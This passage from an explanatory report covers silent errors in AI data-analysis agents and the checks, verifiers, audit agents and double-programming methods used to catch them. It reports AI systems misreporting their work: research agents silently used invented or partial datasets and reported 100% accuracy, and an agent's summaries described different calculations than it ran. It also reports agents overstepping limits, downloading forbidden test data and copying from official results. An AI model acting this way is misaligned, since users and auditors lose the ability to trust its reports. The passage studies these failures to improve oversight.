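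For the immigration question, the researchers collected 4,392 models from "pro", "anti" and neutral agents that had passed the AI review, at a cost of about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average model's own 95% confidence interval, so a reader who saw only one report would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

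Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the analyses were typical of the agents' models. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another explanation is that people and agents favour different methods. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so they are not independent.

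An m-value measures how unusual a result is, not whether it is right. In the eye study, six runs left out the same 184 eyes, so an analysis with the correct number of eyes would have been the outlier among them.

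## Checks applied while the analysis runs

A reviewer reading a finished report has to work back from a number to the step that produced it. In the shop example, the report gives 900, but the mistake is easiest to notice at the join, where three orders turn into four rows. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem for AI data analysis. Many errors cause no failure, and when one does, the error message often comes from a later step than the mistake. The paper recommends routine checks of the important steps. A runtime check does this by testing a single operation, such as a filter or a join, before the next one builds on it.

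### The evidence RADAR collects first

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, which first records facts about the data and then compares the agent's operations with them. RADAR leaves interpreting the question to the language model.

Before the agent receives any questions, a program profiles every file. For each part of a file, such as one sheet of a workbook, it stores the location, the columns, some typical values, and whether it read the whole part or only a sample. The program also groups files that belong together, such as one file per year, so that the agent is less likely to find the 2022 and 2023 files and overlook the one for 2024.

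A language model breaks each question down into the pieces of information it requires. RADAR then ranks the groups of files several times, for example by file names, by column names and by descriptions. A group's score is the sum of 1/(κ + *r*) over the rankings, where *r* is its position in each and κ is a positive constant. This favours groups that match the question in several ways. With κ = 10, a group that comes second in two rankings scores 1/12 + 1/12 = 0.17, while one that comes first in one and thirtieth in the other scores 1/11 + 1/40 = 0.12. The language model picks from the highest-scoring groups, and the agent receives the relevant rows and passages with their locations and a note of what RADAR left out.

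From then on, the agent works with eight types of operation, including loading a table, listing the values in a column, running a database query and running Python code. The agent names each query's input tables and output table, and RADAR records these along with results such as the number of rows.

### Rules that reject and rules that warn

Suppose the agent wants sales in the United States and filters a column for "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The query would run, find nothing and lead to a total of zero. RADAR rejects it and returns the values that do exist, but only if it has a complete list of them. If *d* is the number of different values in the column, ignoring blanks, and *L* is the list that an earlier inspection returned, the list is complete when

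0 < *d* ≤ τ and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

Here |*L*| is the number of entries in the list, |set(*L*)| is the number of different entries, and τ is the largest number of values RADAR will list. In the example, all three counts are 2, so the rule applies. If the agent has seen only the first hundred rows, "United States" could still appear further down, so RADAR allows the query. It also allows the query for a column of 5,000 city names if τ is below 5,000.

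The rule catches filters for values that don't exist, but it doesn't catch incomplete filters. If some rows contain "USA" and others "United States", a filter for either one passes the check and leaves out the sales recorded under the other.

A second rule applies when a query joins two tables that each have several rows without using a key. The agent must either state which rows belong together or confirm that it wants every combination. This stops the merge of the two top-five rankings before it produces 25 rows. In Yan and colleagues' example, the agent then pairs the entries by rank. The rule would not stop the join in the shop example, because that join has a proper key. There the agent would have to notice from the recorded row counts that an order now appears twice.

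RADAR also rejects column names that aren't in any table, and final answers that have the wrong type or lack a required file. It skips a rule if it can't interpret the query or doesn't have the necessary facts. The rules on filters and joins apply to database queries, so they probably miss a faulty merge in the agent's Python code.

A suspicious result may be correct. A filter or join might return no rows because there were no sales, for example, so RADAR checks the values and keys involved and reports what it finds to the agent, which decides what to do. In the case of the inner join that dropped a year, the agent's own inspection of the data had revealed the gap. RADAR recorded that result, and the agent used it to repair the join.

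If a query crashes, RADAR may use a language model to repair it. RADAR discards the repaired query if it uses different data sources from the original, because a repaired query can easily run without an error but answer a different question.

### Results over 1,054 tasks

Yan and colleagues ran RADAR on the same tasks as DS-STAR, the agent in their audit of failed runs:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
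| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Non-deliveries | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered answers | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered answers | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Unlike the newer model on ELT-Bench, RADAR finished more tasks and also made fewer silent errors.

Transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, which accounts for about 70% of the total improvement. Scope errors fell only from about 171 to 161, and they now make up more than half of the remaining silent errors. The difference fits what the rules can test. They can detect a missing join key from the query itself. But if the agent uses the calendar quarter when the company means its fiscal quarter, the query still passes, because every column exists, every filter value occurs in the data and every join has a key.

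The audit's labelling method is unexplained, which matters here too. If the person or model labelling the runs knew which system had produced each one, they could have judged RADAR's runs more leniently.

The checks did not make the analysis slower or more expensive. On the full version of KramaBench, model fees for all 104 tasks came to $1.16 with RADAR and $3.47 with DS-STAR, and the average task took 89 seconds with RADAR and 307 with DS-STAR. RADAR did worse only on the easy DABStep questions, answering 80.6% correctly compared with 86.1% for DS-STAR, a difference of four questions out of 72.

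### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of RADAR matter, Yan and colleagues ran it without runtime validation and then without the initial source evidence:

| Version | Silent errors | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 289 | 72.3% | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Without runtime validation | 377 | 64.6% | 50.6% | 42.2% |
| Without source evidence | 409 | 61.6% | 48.9% | 44.2% |

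Removing runtime validation disabled the rejection rules, the warnings and the automatic repairs together. The 88 additional silent errors therefore result from losing all three, and it is unknown how many the rejection rules alone would have prevented.

In the version without source evidence, every rule was still active, but the agent started with little more than a list of files. It made 409 silent errors, about as many as DS-STAR made without these rules. This suggests that the rules prevent few silent errors unless the agent has first seen the right evidence, because a valid filter doesn't help if the agent applies it to the wrong table.

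The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because Yan and colleagues did not test a version with both parts removed. The rules may have prevented many errors even when the evidence was missing. DS-STAR's similar total doesn't prove it either, since the two systems differ in many other ways.

Whether evidence or validation matters more also depends on the task. On KramaBench, where the agent has to search through large collections of files, removing evidence lowered scores more than removing validation. The reverse was true on DABStep, which has only seven files but long chains of fee rules. About 70% of the points lost without validation came from DABStep, whose hard tasks all derive from 23 core questions, so the benefit of validation could be quite different in a company with other kinds of questions.

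### Language models that judge each step

DS-STAR (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also checks its work during the run, but with a language model instead of rules. The agent plans one step, writes the code and runs it. A verifier, which is another call to a language model, then uses the question, plan, code and output to judge whether the plan is sufficient to answer the question. If it isn't, a further call decides whether to add a step or to go back and discard everything from the first faulty step onwards. This can repeat for up to 20 rounds.

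Nam and colleagues tested several versions on the 378 hard DABStep questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The numbers here are calculated from their percentages:

| Version of DS-STAR | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Complete | 171 |
| Verifier sees only the question and the plan | 166 |
| Verifier runs on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B | 161 |
| No verifier, whole plan written at once | 131 |
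| No descriptions of the files | 102 |

The version without the verifier got 40 fewer answers correct, but it also wrote the whole plan in advance, so some of the loss may come from planning without seeing intermediate results.

The verifier did almost as well without access to the code or the output, and a small model did the job nearly as well as a large one. Nam and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests that the verifier mostly detects missing steps in a plan and rarely detects wrong numbers, because it can't check numbers it isn't given. That would explain how an agent with a verifier could still make 405 silent errors in the later audit, though that audit used a different main model.

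As with RADAR, the agent depended heavily on information about its sources. Removing the file descriptions reduced the number of correct answers more than removing the verifier did.

A process reward model is a more specialised kind of judge, a language model trained to score every step of another model's work. The method has been successful in mathematics. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three existing reward models on part of DABStep. An agent attempted each question up to 16 times, and the reward model chose the attempt whose steps it scored highest. None of the three did better than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer without evaluating the steps.

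The reward models approved steps that ran without an error but did the wrong thing. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a risk zone on a map of deforestation and saved the image, but the zone was missing from the map. The models also penalized harmless exploration. When an agent guessed a column's name, got an error message and then looked up the right name, the models often treated the first guess as a fatal mistake.

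Qiu and colleagues therefore trained their own reward model, DataPRM, which can run code on the data to test a step. It scores a correct step as 1, an error that ruins the analysis as 0, and an error that the agent can still correct as 0.5. With 16 attempts per question, the methods chose this many correct answers on the 450 DABStep tasks (again calculated from percentages):

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
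|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model for mathematics | 131 |
| Majority vote | 171 |
| The agent's own model scores the steps | 179 |
| DataPRM | 184 |

DataPRM, a model with 4 billion parameters, slightly outperformed one with 235 billion, so it can check steps with relatively little compute. But its lead over a majority vote is only 13 tasks.

In Qiu and colleagues' results, access to the data helped the verifier mainly when there were few attempts to choose from, although they call this access critical. With four attempts, a version of the verifier that only reasoned about the text chose 152 correct answers, and one that could also run code on the data chose 165. With 16 attempts, the numbers were 175 and 179. Better checking can't help if every attempt is wrong, for example because the agent misreads the same fee rule each time.

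### Restricting the agent to tested tools

Another approach is to stop the agent from writing the risky parts of the code. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, by Zhou, Qian and Leung, describes ESFlow, a system for researchers who study rivers and land surfaces with climate simulations. Experts wrote and tested its 24 tools, about 5,000 lines of code for jobs such as converting units and averaging over a river basin. The language model chooses the tools, fills in their settings and specifies how the output of one feeds into the next. A program checks this plan against the list of tools before running anything. If a step fails, the program skips every later step that depends on it.

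Six language models attempted seven tasks four times each, both with ESFlow and by writing a Python script. If a run crashed, the model received the error message and had up to three chances to fix the error.

| Outcome of 168 runs | ESFlow, first attempt | ESFlow, after repairs | Python, first attempt | Python, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
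| Obviously wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

Repairing the Python scripts led to more silent errors. Repairs turned 61 crashes into finished analyses, but only six of these were correct and 39 were silently wrong. An error message can show the model why the program stopped, but not whether the method is right. The three strongest models produced 26 of the 39 new silent failures.

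The comparison disadvantages the Python scripts more than it appears to. A result counted as correct only if its numbers were identical to those of a reference workflow, so a sound script with a slightly different method would have failed. In one silent failure, GPT-5's script mistakenly ignored the share of each coastal grid cell that is sea, but its averages were still within 1% to 2% of the reference. The models also wrote each script in one go, without first looking at the data as most agents can. The tasks were ones that the 24 tools could handle, so such tools would help less in a company whose questions often fall outside what they cover.

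The direction of the result is still convincing, because the tools removed entire categories of error. Of the 27 silent failures on the first attempt at a script, 24 came from errors in units, averaging and weighting, or the choice of method. ESFlow had no silent failures of these kinds. All eight of its silent failures came from one small model, o4-mini, and were caused by a wrong setting. On one task, o4-mini read "1985–1989" as the two years 1985 and 1989 in all four runs, so the tools ran correctly but on the wrong period. This is a scope error, a kind that RADAR's rules also barely helped with.

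Zhou and colleagues also found that different models made the same mistakes in their scripts. On one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flows by month before looking for extremes, which smooths out the extremes. Comparing several models' answers would not have exposed this error, but a tested tool prevents it. The tools need maintenance, though, because if the simulation changes a variable's name or unit, an old tool may keep running and produce silent errors for everyone who uses it.

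### Questions about assumptions before the work starts

Scope errors often begin with an assumption that the agent never states. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman studied whether agents can be prompted to state such assumptions while preparing data. In one example, a file lists the members of the S&P 500 share index, with one row per date and all the companies in a single cell, separated by commas. An agent that expects one company per cell might keep only the first, then produce a table of that company's monthly returns and label it as the index.

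One benchmark has 33 versions of ten tasks and scores the data and the warnings separately. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 first worked as usual and then followed a fixed routine called Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve, which has the model consider possible hazards before it touches the data and check the result afterwards. With the routine, the share of hazards it mentioned rose from about 74% to 90%, and its average score rose by about a quarter.

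Most of the gain came from the planning stage and from submitting the final answer more reliably. Asking the model to criticise its result and try again contributed only about 6%. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that agents often fail to mention a hazard because nothing in their routine prompts them to. This agrees with the tests on ambiguous requests, where Gemini 3 Flash often noticed a problem without reporting it.

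The scoring program looks for keywords in the agent's explanation, so it can give credit for a warning that the agent ignored. In one run, GPT-4o-mini repeated the documentation's vocabulary but did not apply the policy in its code. A list of assumptions is therefore most useful if someone reads it or a program tests it.

More documentation did not always help, either. When the instructions hinted at a particular hazard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 16 of 23 tasks (70%) with the data alone and 13 (57%) when it also received the documentation. Each task had only one run, so the difference of three tasks may be chance, but in another task the extra reading used up the agent's allowance of steps.

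### Layers of checks on extracted values

Errors can also be present in the data before the analysis starts, particularly if an AI system copied the numbers from documents. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, collect measurements of electro-optic materials, which change how they bend light when a voltage is applied. The measurements are scattered over five decades of papers with different symbols and units. A language model extracts them, and the values then pass through five layers of checks:

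1. Is the record complete, and does it point to a place in a paper?
2. Is the value physically possible?
3. Does it agree with other papers on the same material?
4. Does it fit what a statistical model would predict?
5. Does a person accept it, starting with the most suspicious values?

In the latest run, a verification step stopped 402 of 816 values and recorded a reason for each. It rejected 187 and held the other 215 for review. The step was not strict enough, because 30 of the 112 accepted values that the team compared with a hand-made reference were defective. Simple additional checks caught 21 of the 30 without using the reference. Most of these checks were symmetry rules, under which certain coefficients must be zero in certain crystals. If the checks had removed only those 21 values, the share of defective values would have fallen from 27% to 10%.

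The simplest test of whether a value is physically possible is to check that it falls within a permitted range. This catches a percentage of 140, or a battery that stores more charge than its material can hold. But it catches a unit error only if the error pushes the value out of range. Two common notations for electro-optic coefficients can differ by a factor of two, and a value twice as large as it should be often still looks reasonable. A range check is also unlikely to catch correct numbers in the wrong place, for example under the wrong coefficient, which made up nearly half of the wrong entries in an earlier run of the same pipeline.

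Equations that connect several measurements are stricter, because one wrong value makes the two sides unequal. For two well-measured crystals, such equations caught eight of ten realistic errors and showed which value was wrong. Fewer such equations apply to business data, but some totals must still match, such as the value of the shop's orders before and after the join.

Manoj and colleagues also tested the layers on an artificial dataset in which they knew every error. Together, the layers found 81% of the errors with a precision of 85%, so roughly one flag in seven was a false alarm. The system could catch errors even for materials that only one paper had reported, which can't be checked against other papers.

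The remaining errors matter more for rankings than for averages, because a ranking picks out extreme values and errors are often extreme. Before cleaning, 89% of the twenty largest values in the artificial data were errors. A misplaced decimal point can easily put an ordinary material at the top of a list, and the same can happen when a manager asks for the five best customers or the ten most profitable products. An average over thousands of rows would hide such mistakes or change only slightly.

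### Agents that check each other's work

Companies can also divide an analysis among several agents and have them review one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks with two conflicting goals. In one, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

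The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating 27 and discharging 73 would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both the safety and cost goals, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers compared the choice of a single agent with that of a team.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

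Review by other agents did not reliably make the program safe. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to test the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, let it change any part of the code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

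Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that a problem is someone else's job. Each programmer on a team finished one part, but teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did. They also less often discovered that it missed patients, and less often fixed the problem after discovering it. Among runs that were alike in whether they tested the program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points, which could be chance.

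This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the behaviours were not randomly assigned and a language model identified them from the transcripts. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models were versions of Claude.

The experiment also measured a choice between goals, and a program that misses patients to save money is not necessarily a silent error. For data analysis, the likely lesson is that errors can go unnoticed when each agent's work is checked only within its own task. Suppose one agent cleans the shop's tables, a second joins them and a third adds up the column. Each could pass a review of its own step, since every row in the joined table is true and the sum is correct. They would catch the 900 only if one of them had the job of comparing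 the final total with the original orders.

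## Reviews with access to the code, the data and the record of the run

An agent can compare the shop's final total with the original orders only if it has the orders table. Likewise, the material any reviewer receives limits which errors they can find.

| The reviewer gets | Errors within reach | Errors out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Contradictions, unsupported conclusions, missing explanations | A wrong number that appears consistently throughout |
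| The code | Wrong joins, filters, boundaries and tests, and most leakage | Discarded analyses, and how many rows a join really duplicated |
| The run record | Row counts, discarded analyses, and numbers that changed on their way into the report | A wrong step that the agent recorded accurately and nobody questions |
| The data, for a re-analysis | Any mistake that the second analyst doesn't repeat | A misreading that both analysts share, and faults in the data themselves |

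Suppose the shop's report consistently gives the order total as 900. A reviewer who reads only the report has no reason to object, but one who reads the code sees a sum over a joined table and may become suspicious. The run record shows three rows before the join and four after it. A second analyst who adds up the orders table gets 600 instead of 900.

A re-analysis doesn't replace the other reviews, though, because a second analyst who sees only the data can't tell whether the agent used the method that the report describes.

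### The paper alone, or the paper with code and logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the extra material helps reviewers. They gave the research systems Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 an invented task of classifying strings of symbols.

Some of the faults could not be detected from the finished papers. Agent Laboratory tested its model on only part of the data in one run and made up a dataset to save time in another, and neither paper mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies of 100% in three runs, although the researchers had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a valid test should have given around 80% or 70%. The system had used smaller or invented datasets instead. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels could have mistaken the result for a breakthrough.

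Selective reporting was just as hard to detect. The AI Scientist v2 chooses the most promising of several experiments to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave it five and swapped their test results, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The system chose that experiment in 49% of trials, compared with 0% before the swap. A paper about the chosen experiment would look normal, because the evidence of selective reporting is in the four experiments that the system passed over.

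The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of flaw. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw.

| Flaw | Detection rate: paper alone | Detection rate: with code and logs | False alarm rate: paper alone | False alarm rate: with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
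| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did barely better than a coin toss. For leakage it did worse than a coin toss, flagging sound projects more often than flawed ones. If 28% of analyses were wrong, as in the earlier illustration, 27% of those that passed this review would be wrong. With code and logs, that share would fall to about 11%, but half of the analyses the auditor flagged would be sound.

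These rates probably overstate the auditor's ability, because its instructions named the flaw to look for and explained how to recognise it. The researchers also created some of the flaws themselves, for example by editing the code so that the training rows included the test rows and then changing the logs to match. The auditor's model dates from spring 2025, and newer ones may do better. The experiment can't separate the effects of the code and the logs, because the auditor received them together.

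Access to the code doesn't guarantee a precise review either. A health economic model is usually a large spreadsheet that estimates the costs and benefits of a treatment, so a reviewer has the formulas and the data in one file. *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health Economic Model* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a real cancer model with about 91,000 formula cells. The researchers planted 72 errors, each in a separate copy of the model, and a single round of review found 78% to 83% of them. *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent* (2026) compared three kinds of reviewer on such models within a fixed time. An agent built for the job had a precision of 85%, compared with 31% for an ordinary language model, which cited nonexistent references in some of its objections.

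### Checking a report against the run record

Agents can produce far more logs and code than anyone wants to read. *DiscoveryAgent*, a research system from Stanford, therefore saves its work in a fixed structure. It keeps a file for each request to a subordinate agent, with the question, the result and the state of the project, and it stores each code change with the number of the step that caused it. A separate audit agent can search these files and answer questions such as where a number came from. In its usual mode, the audit agent can read the work under review but not change it.

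To test the audit agent, the researchers took 50 claims from a final report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 of them. Some changes inflated a number or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or described a validation that had never happened. GPT-5.6 Sol then labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of falsified claims.

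They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and the detection rate in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

An auditor that finds 24 of the 25 falsified claims and wrongly flags one sound claim has a precision and a detection rate of 96%, so its F1 is 0.96. F1 is low if either precision or the detection rate is low. GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 0.965 with the run record and 0.268 with the report alone.

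Half of the claims were false, which makes a high F1 easier to reach than in ordinary work. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67. The auditor with only the report scored 0.268, so it must have flagged few of the false claims. Finding four of the 25 without a false alarm would give about the same score. The auditor may still have judged well, because "uncertain" counted as a miss and is often the right verdict for a claim that the auditor can't check.

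How an agent organises its record also affects what auditors catch. When the researchers ran the same test on two other systems, auditors did less well, even though the records contained the evidence. One falsified report gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the data summary referred to the true value's file without including the value itself. Another falsified report left out a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

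A score of 0.965 means that the auditor could tell whether the report matched the record, not that the analysis was right. If an agent computes, records and reports 900, the claim counts as supported even if 900 is wrong.

An audit agent can still help expose a faulty analysis if someone asks about the method. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to group genes that descend from a common ancestor. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, which put all genes starting with "CD" in one family, although many are unrelated. A later audit found the error, and the conclusion of that research round no longer held. Another audit found that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The researchers returned to the last state before the download, blocked the source and reran the later steps. Without a saved state for each step, they might have had to start over.

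### People with an audit agent

The same researchers tested whether the audit agent helps people. They had language models suggest 75 falsifications for a paper that DiscoveryAgent had produced about predicting the effects of mutations. They removed duplicates and those that were easy or nearly impossible to find, then planted the remaining 36. Eight machine learning researchers, randomly assigned to two groups of four, had an hour to review the paper.

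| | Paper and code | Paper, code, run record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate (calculated) | 0.7% | 9.7% |

*DiscoveryAgent* reports that reviewers with the audit agent found "14x" more errors (3.50 versus 0.25) and that their findings matched planted errors at "nine times" the rate (42.4% versus 4.8%). The first ratio is larger because these reviewers also reported more problems overall. Both ratios depend on the single error that the other group found. If that group had found two, "14x" would have been "7x".

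Even with the audit agent's help, the average reviewer missed nine out of ten planted errors. In the trial on published papers, teams without AI found about 22% of the known errors, but they had seven hours and worked together. The other 19 problems that reviewers reported with the audit agent's help weren't necessarily false alarms, because an AI-written paper can have errors that nobody planted.

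The group with the run record also had an AI to search it, while the group with only the paper and code was not allowed to use any AI tools. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having an AI assistant. A third group with an ordinary coding agent but no run record would show how much the record itself adds.

The gap between the auditor's near-perfect score and the reviewers' 9.7% suggests that the way people used the tool limited their score. In the automated test, the auditor checked every claim on a numbered list, whereas the reviewers had a whole paper and chose what to ask. A person who told the audit agent to extract every claim and check them one by one might find far more, though the experiment didn't test this. One participant also corrected the audit agent by pointing to a figure that contradicted its objection, and the agent withdrew the objection.

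### Comparing the stated computation with the executed one

Reviewing the record is easier if the agent first writes down what it intends to compute. Dutta and Moharir call such a statement an execution contract. For the question about revenue per active customer, the contract lists the two tables, the column that joins them, the filters for active and non-trial customers, the grouping by region, and the formula (total revenue divided by the number of distinct customers). A program can then check whether those columns exist, whether the query excludes trial accounts, and whether the reported region is the one the query returned.

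They use the term "trace integrity" for a computation that passes. They tested for it on 100 database questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, under three sets of instructions. Each question came with a reference query, so the checker could compare the joins, filters, grouping and calculations in the agent's query with those in the reference. Where there was a contract, the checker also compared it with the agent's query.

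| Instructions | Correct answers | Queries that passed the check | Correct answers whose query failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 20 | 39 | 11 (55.0%) |
| Summarise the steps in words, then write the query | 22 | 43 | 13 (59.1%) |
| Write a contract, then the query | 24 | 40 | 11 (45.8%) |

Of the 66 correct answers, 35 came from queries that failed the check. Some of these answers were right by accident, like the shop total of 600, where two unpaid orders cancel out the duplicate. Others probably came from sound queries in an unfamiliar form, since the checker rejects any query it can't show to be equivalent to the reference. Dutta and Moharir warn against reading the percentages as a rate of wrong programs. The differences between the three sets of instructions could easily be due to chance.

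The published counts show that queries that passed the check in this experiment were no more likely to be correct than queries that failed it. Of the 249 queries that ran, 122 passed, and 31 of these (25%) gave the correct answer. Of the 127 that failed, 35 (28%) did. The scoring may be part of the reason, because it compared whole result tables and may have rejected harmless differences such as an extra column. The result might also be different with a more accurate agent. Until someone shows that, managers have little reason to treat a passed check of this kind as a sign that the number is correct.

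The agent's description of its work was less reliable than its code. When the agent first summarised its steps in words, 83 of the 100 queries ran, but only 67 runs passed a check that the answer agreed with both the query and the summary. The summary a manager reads may therefore describe a different calculation from the one the agent ran.

At work there is usually no reference query, so a program can only compare the query with the contract. This catches a forgotten filter but not a misunderstanding that is already in the contract. The sample contract in the paper gives the period as "last_quarter", just as the analyst did, without saying whether this means the calendar quarter or the company's fiscal one, so a query for either would match it.

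*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system, CLEAR-Med, that adds a second model to such checks. A program first tests the query, the patient group, the arithmetic and the units. A model from a different company then reviews the question, query, result and draft answer. It can accept the answer, ask for a repair or decline to answer, but it may not supply a number itself. If it asks for a repair, it sends instructions to the first agent, which writes and runs a new query, and the whole review starts again. After a second failure the system gives no answer. If the reviewing model is good enough, the system withholds answers that would otherwise have contained silent errors.

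### Double programming in clinical trials

Drug companies have long used re-analysis to check their work. In double programming, one programmer writes the program that produces the official results. A second programmer writes another program from the same specification and raw data, without seeing the first. If the outputs differ, the programmers find out why.

The method takes a lot of work. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*, cite an estimate that checking takes 30% to 50% of all programming effort. They also note that the FDA, the US drug regulator, requires "appropriate controls" but not double programming. Gamble (2023), in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, notes that Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials, gives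 statisticians little guidance on how to validate their programs.

Second analyses vary a good deal in how independent they are. *An Internet-based emotion regulation intervention versus no intervention for non-suicidal self-injury* is the plan for a trial of an online programme for adolescents who harm themselves. Under the plan, two statisticians analyse the data separately without knowing which group received the programme. The trial's leaders compare the two reports and write a conclusion for each possible assignment of the groups before they learn the real one. These steps protect against wishful interpretation as well as slips. But both statisticians use the same pre-programmed report template, so an unsuitable method in the template would appear in both results.

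In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, one researcher prepares a dossier on each drug trial. Another then re-analyses the main outcome without seeing the trial's report, journal article, statistical plan or code, and is told not to look for them. The researchers had planned to wait a year to get each dataset, but delays were generally longer than they had expected.

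### How many errors a second program misses

If both programmers make the same mistake, the outputs agree and nobody notices. Zheng's *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation* found no earlier research on how often this happens and built a mathematical model of it. The model divides a program into small steps. It assumes that each programmer makes errors at random, independently of the other, and that an error goes undetected if both make one at the same step.

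Suppose a program has 100 steps and each programmer has a 2% chance of getting any given step wrong. The official program will contain two errors on average. The second programmer has a 2% chance of also going wrong at each of those steps, so the comparison exposes 98% of the errors, and an undetected one remains in about one program in 25.

Many discrepancies are a bad sign even after the two programmers have resolved them all. They indicate high error rates, which make it more likely that both programmers made a mistake at the same step.

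Zheng also concludes that programmers with similar styles and knowledge leave more undetected errors, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the model. The model shows only that, for the same total number of errors, the product of two error rates is largest when the rates are equal (2% × 2% is 0.04%, while 1% × 3% is 0.03%). The problem with programmers who think alike is that their errors aren't independent. If half of the errors in the official program come from both programmers misreading the specification in the same way, the comparison exposes only 49% of the errors instead of 98%. Zheng checked the formulas by simulation, not against real programs, so the share of errors that both programmers make remains unknown.

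### An agent as the second programmer

Yan and Zhang, of the drug company Merck, had Claude take the role of the second programmer. They used a public dataset from an Alzheimer's trial with 254 patients, which already had validated results. Before writing any code, the agent had to set out how it understood each variable, where the data would come from and what the specification left open. A person reviewed this plan and settled the open points.

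The agent's five datasets, with 51,294 records in total, closely matched the validated ones, with an average match per dataset of 97.1% to 100%. But the agent assigned the wrong visit number to 9.1% of the 12,463 records from a memory test, or more than 1,100 records. Most of these errors probably come from a single rule about which visits count towards which week.

Yan and Zhang attribute the remaining mismatches to gaps in the specification and state that the agent's plan had flagged them in advance. Their figures don't quite support the claim about flagging. The plan for the laboratory data listed no open points, yet one variable differed in 3.8% of records because the agent wrote "N", "H" and "L" instead of "NORMAL", "HIGH" and "LOW". The dataset with the lowest match had also gone through the process for simple cases, which doesn't include extra human review.

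The agent broke the independence rule once. The specification didn't give the size below which a hospital's patients were pooled with others, so the agent looked it up in the validated dataset. An automatic check of the code caught this. In real use, the agent would have no access to the official results, but the episode illustrates how an agent's results can match official ones because it copied from them.

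The process took about 84 minutes, including 46 that people spent reviewing plans. A human programmer would need an estimated three to five working days. The test doesn't provide a detection rate, because the official datasets were sound and nobody planted errors to see whether the agent's version would expose them. Every mismatch was therefore a false alarm or a matter of convention. Yan and Zhang also acknowledge that if one copy of Claude writes the official program and another checks it, the two will tend to misinterpret the same sentences.

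### Repeated runs, voting and shared misreadings

The cheapest way to re-analyze the data is to run the same agent again. This helps only if the agent's errors vary from run to run. Suppose an agent gets 100 questions and misreads ten of them the same way every time. On each of the other 90, it has a 20% chance of a random slip, and different slips lead to different wrong numbers.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
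|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Two runs agree | 68 | 10 | 15% |
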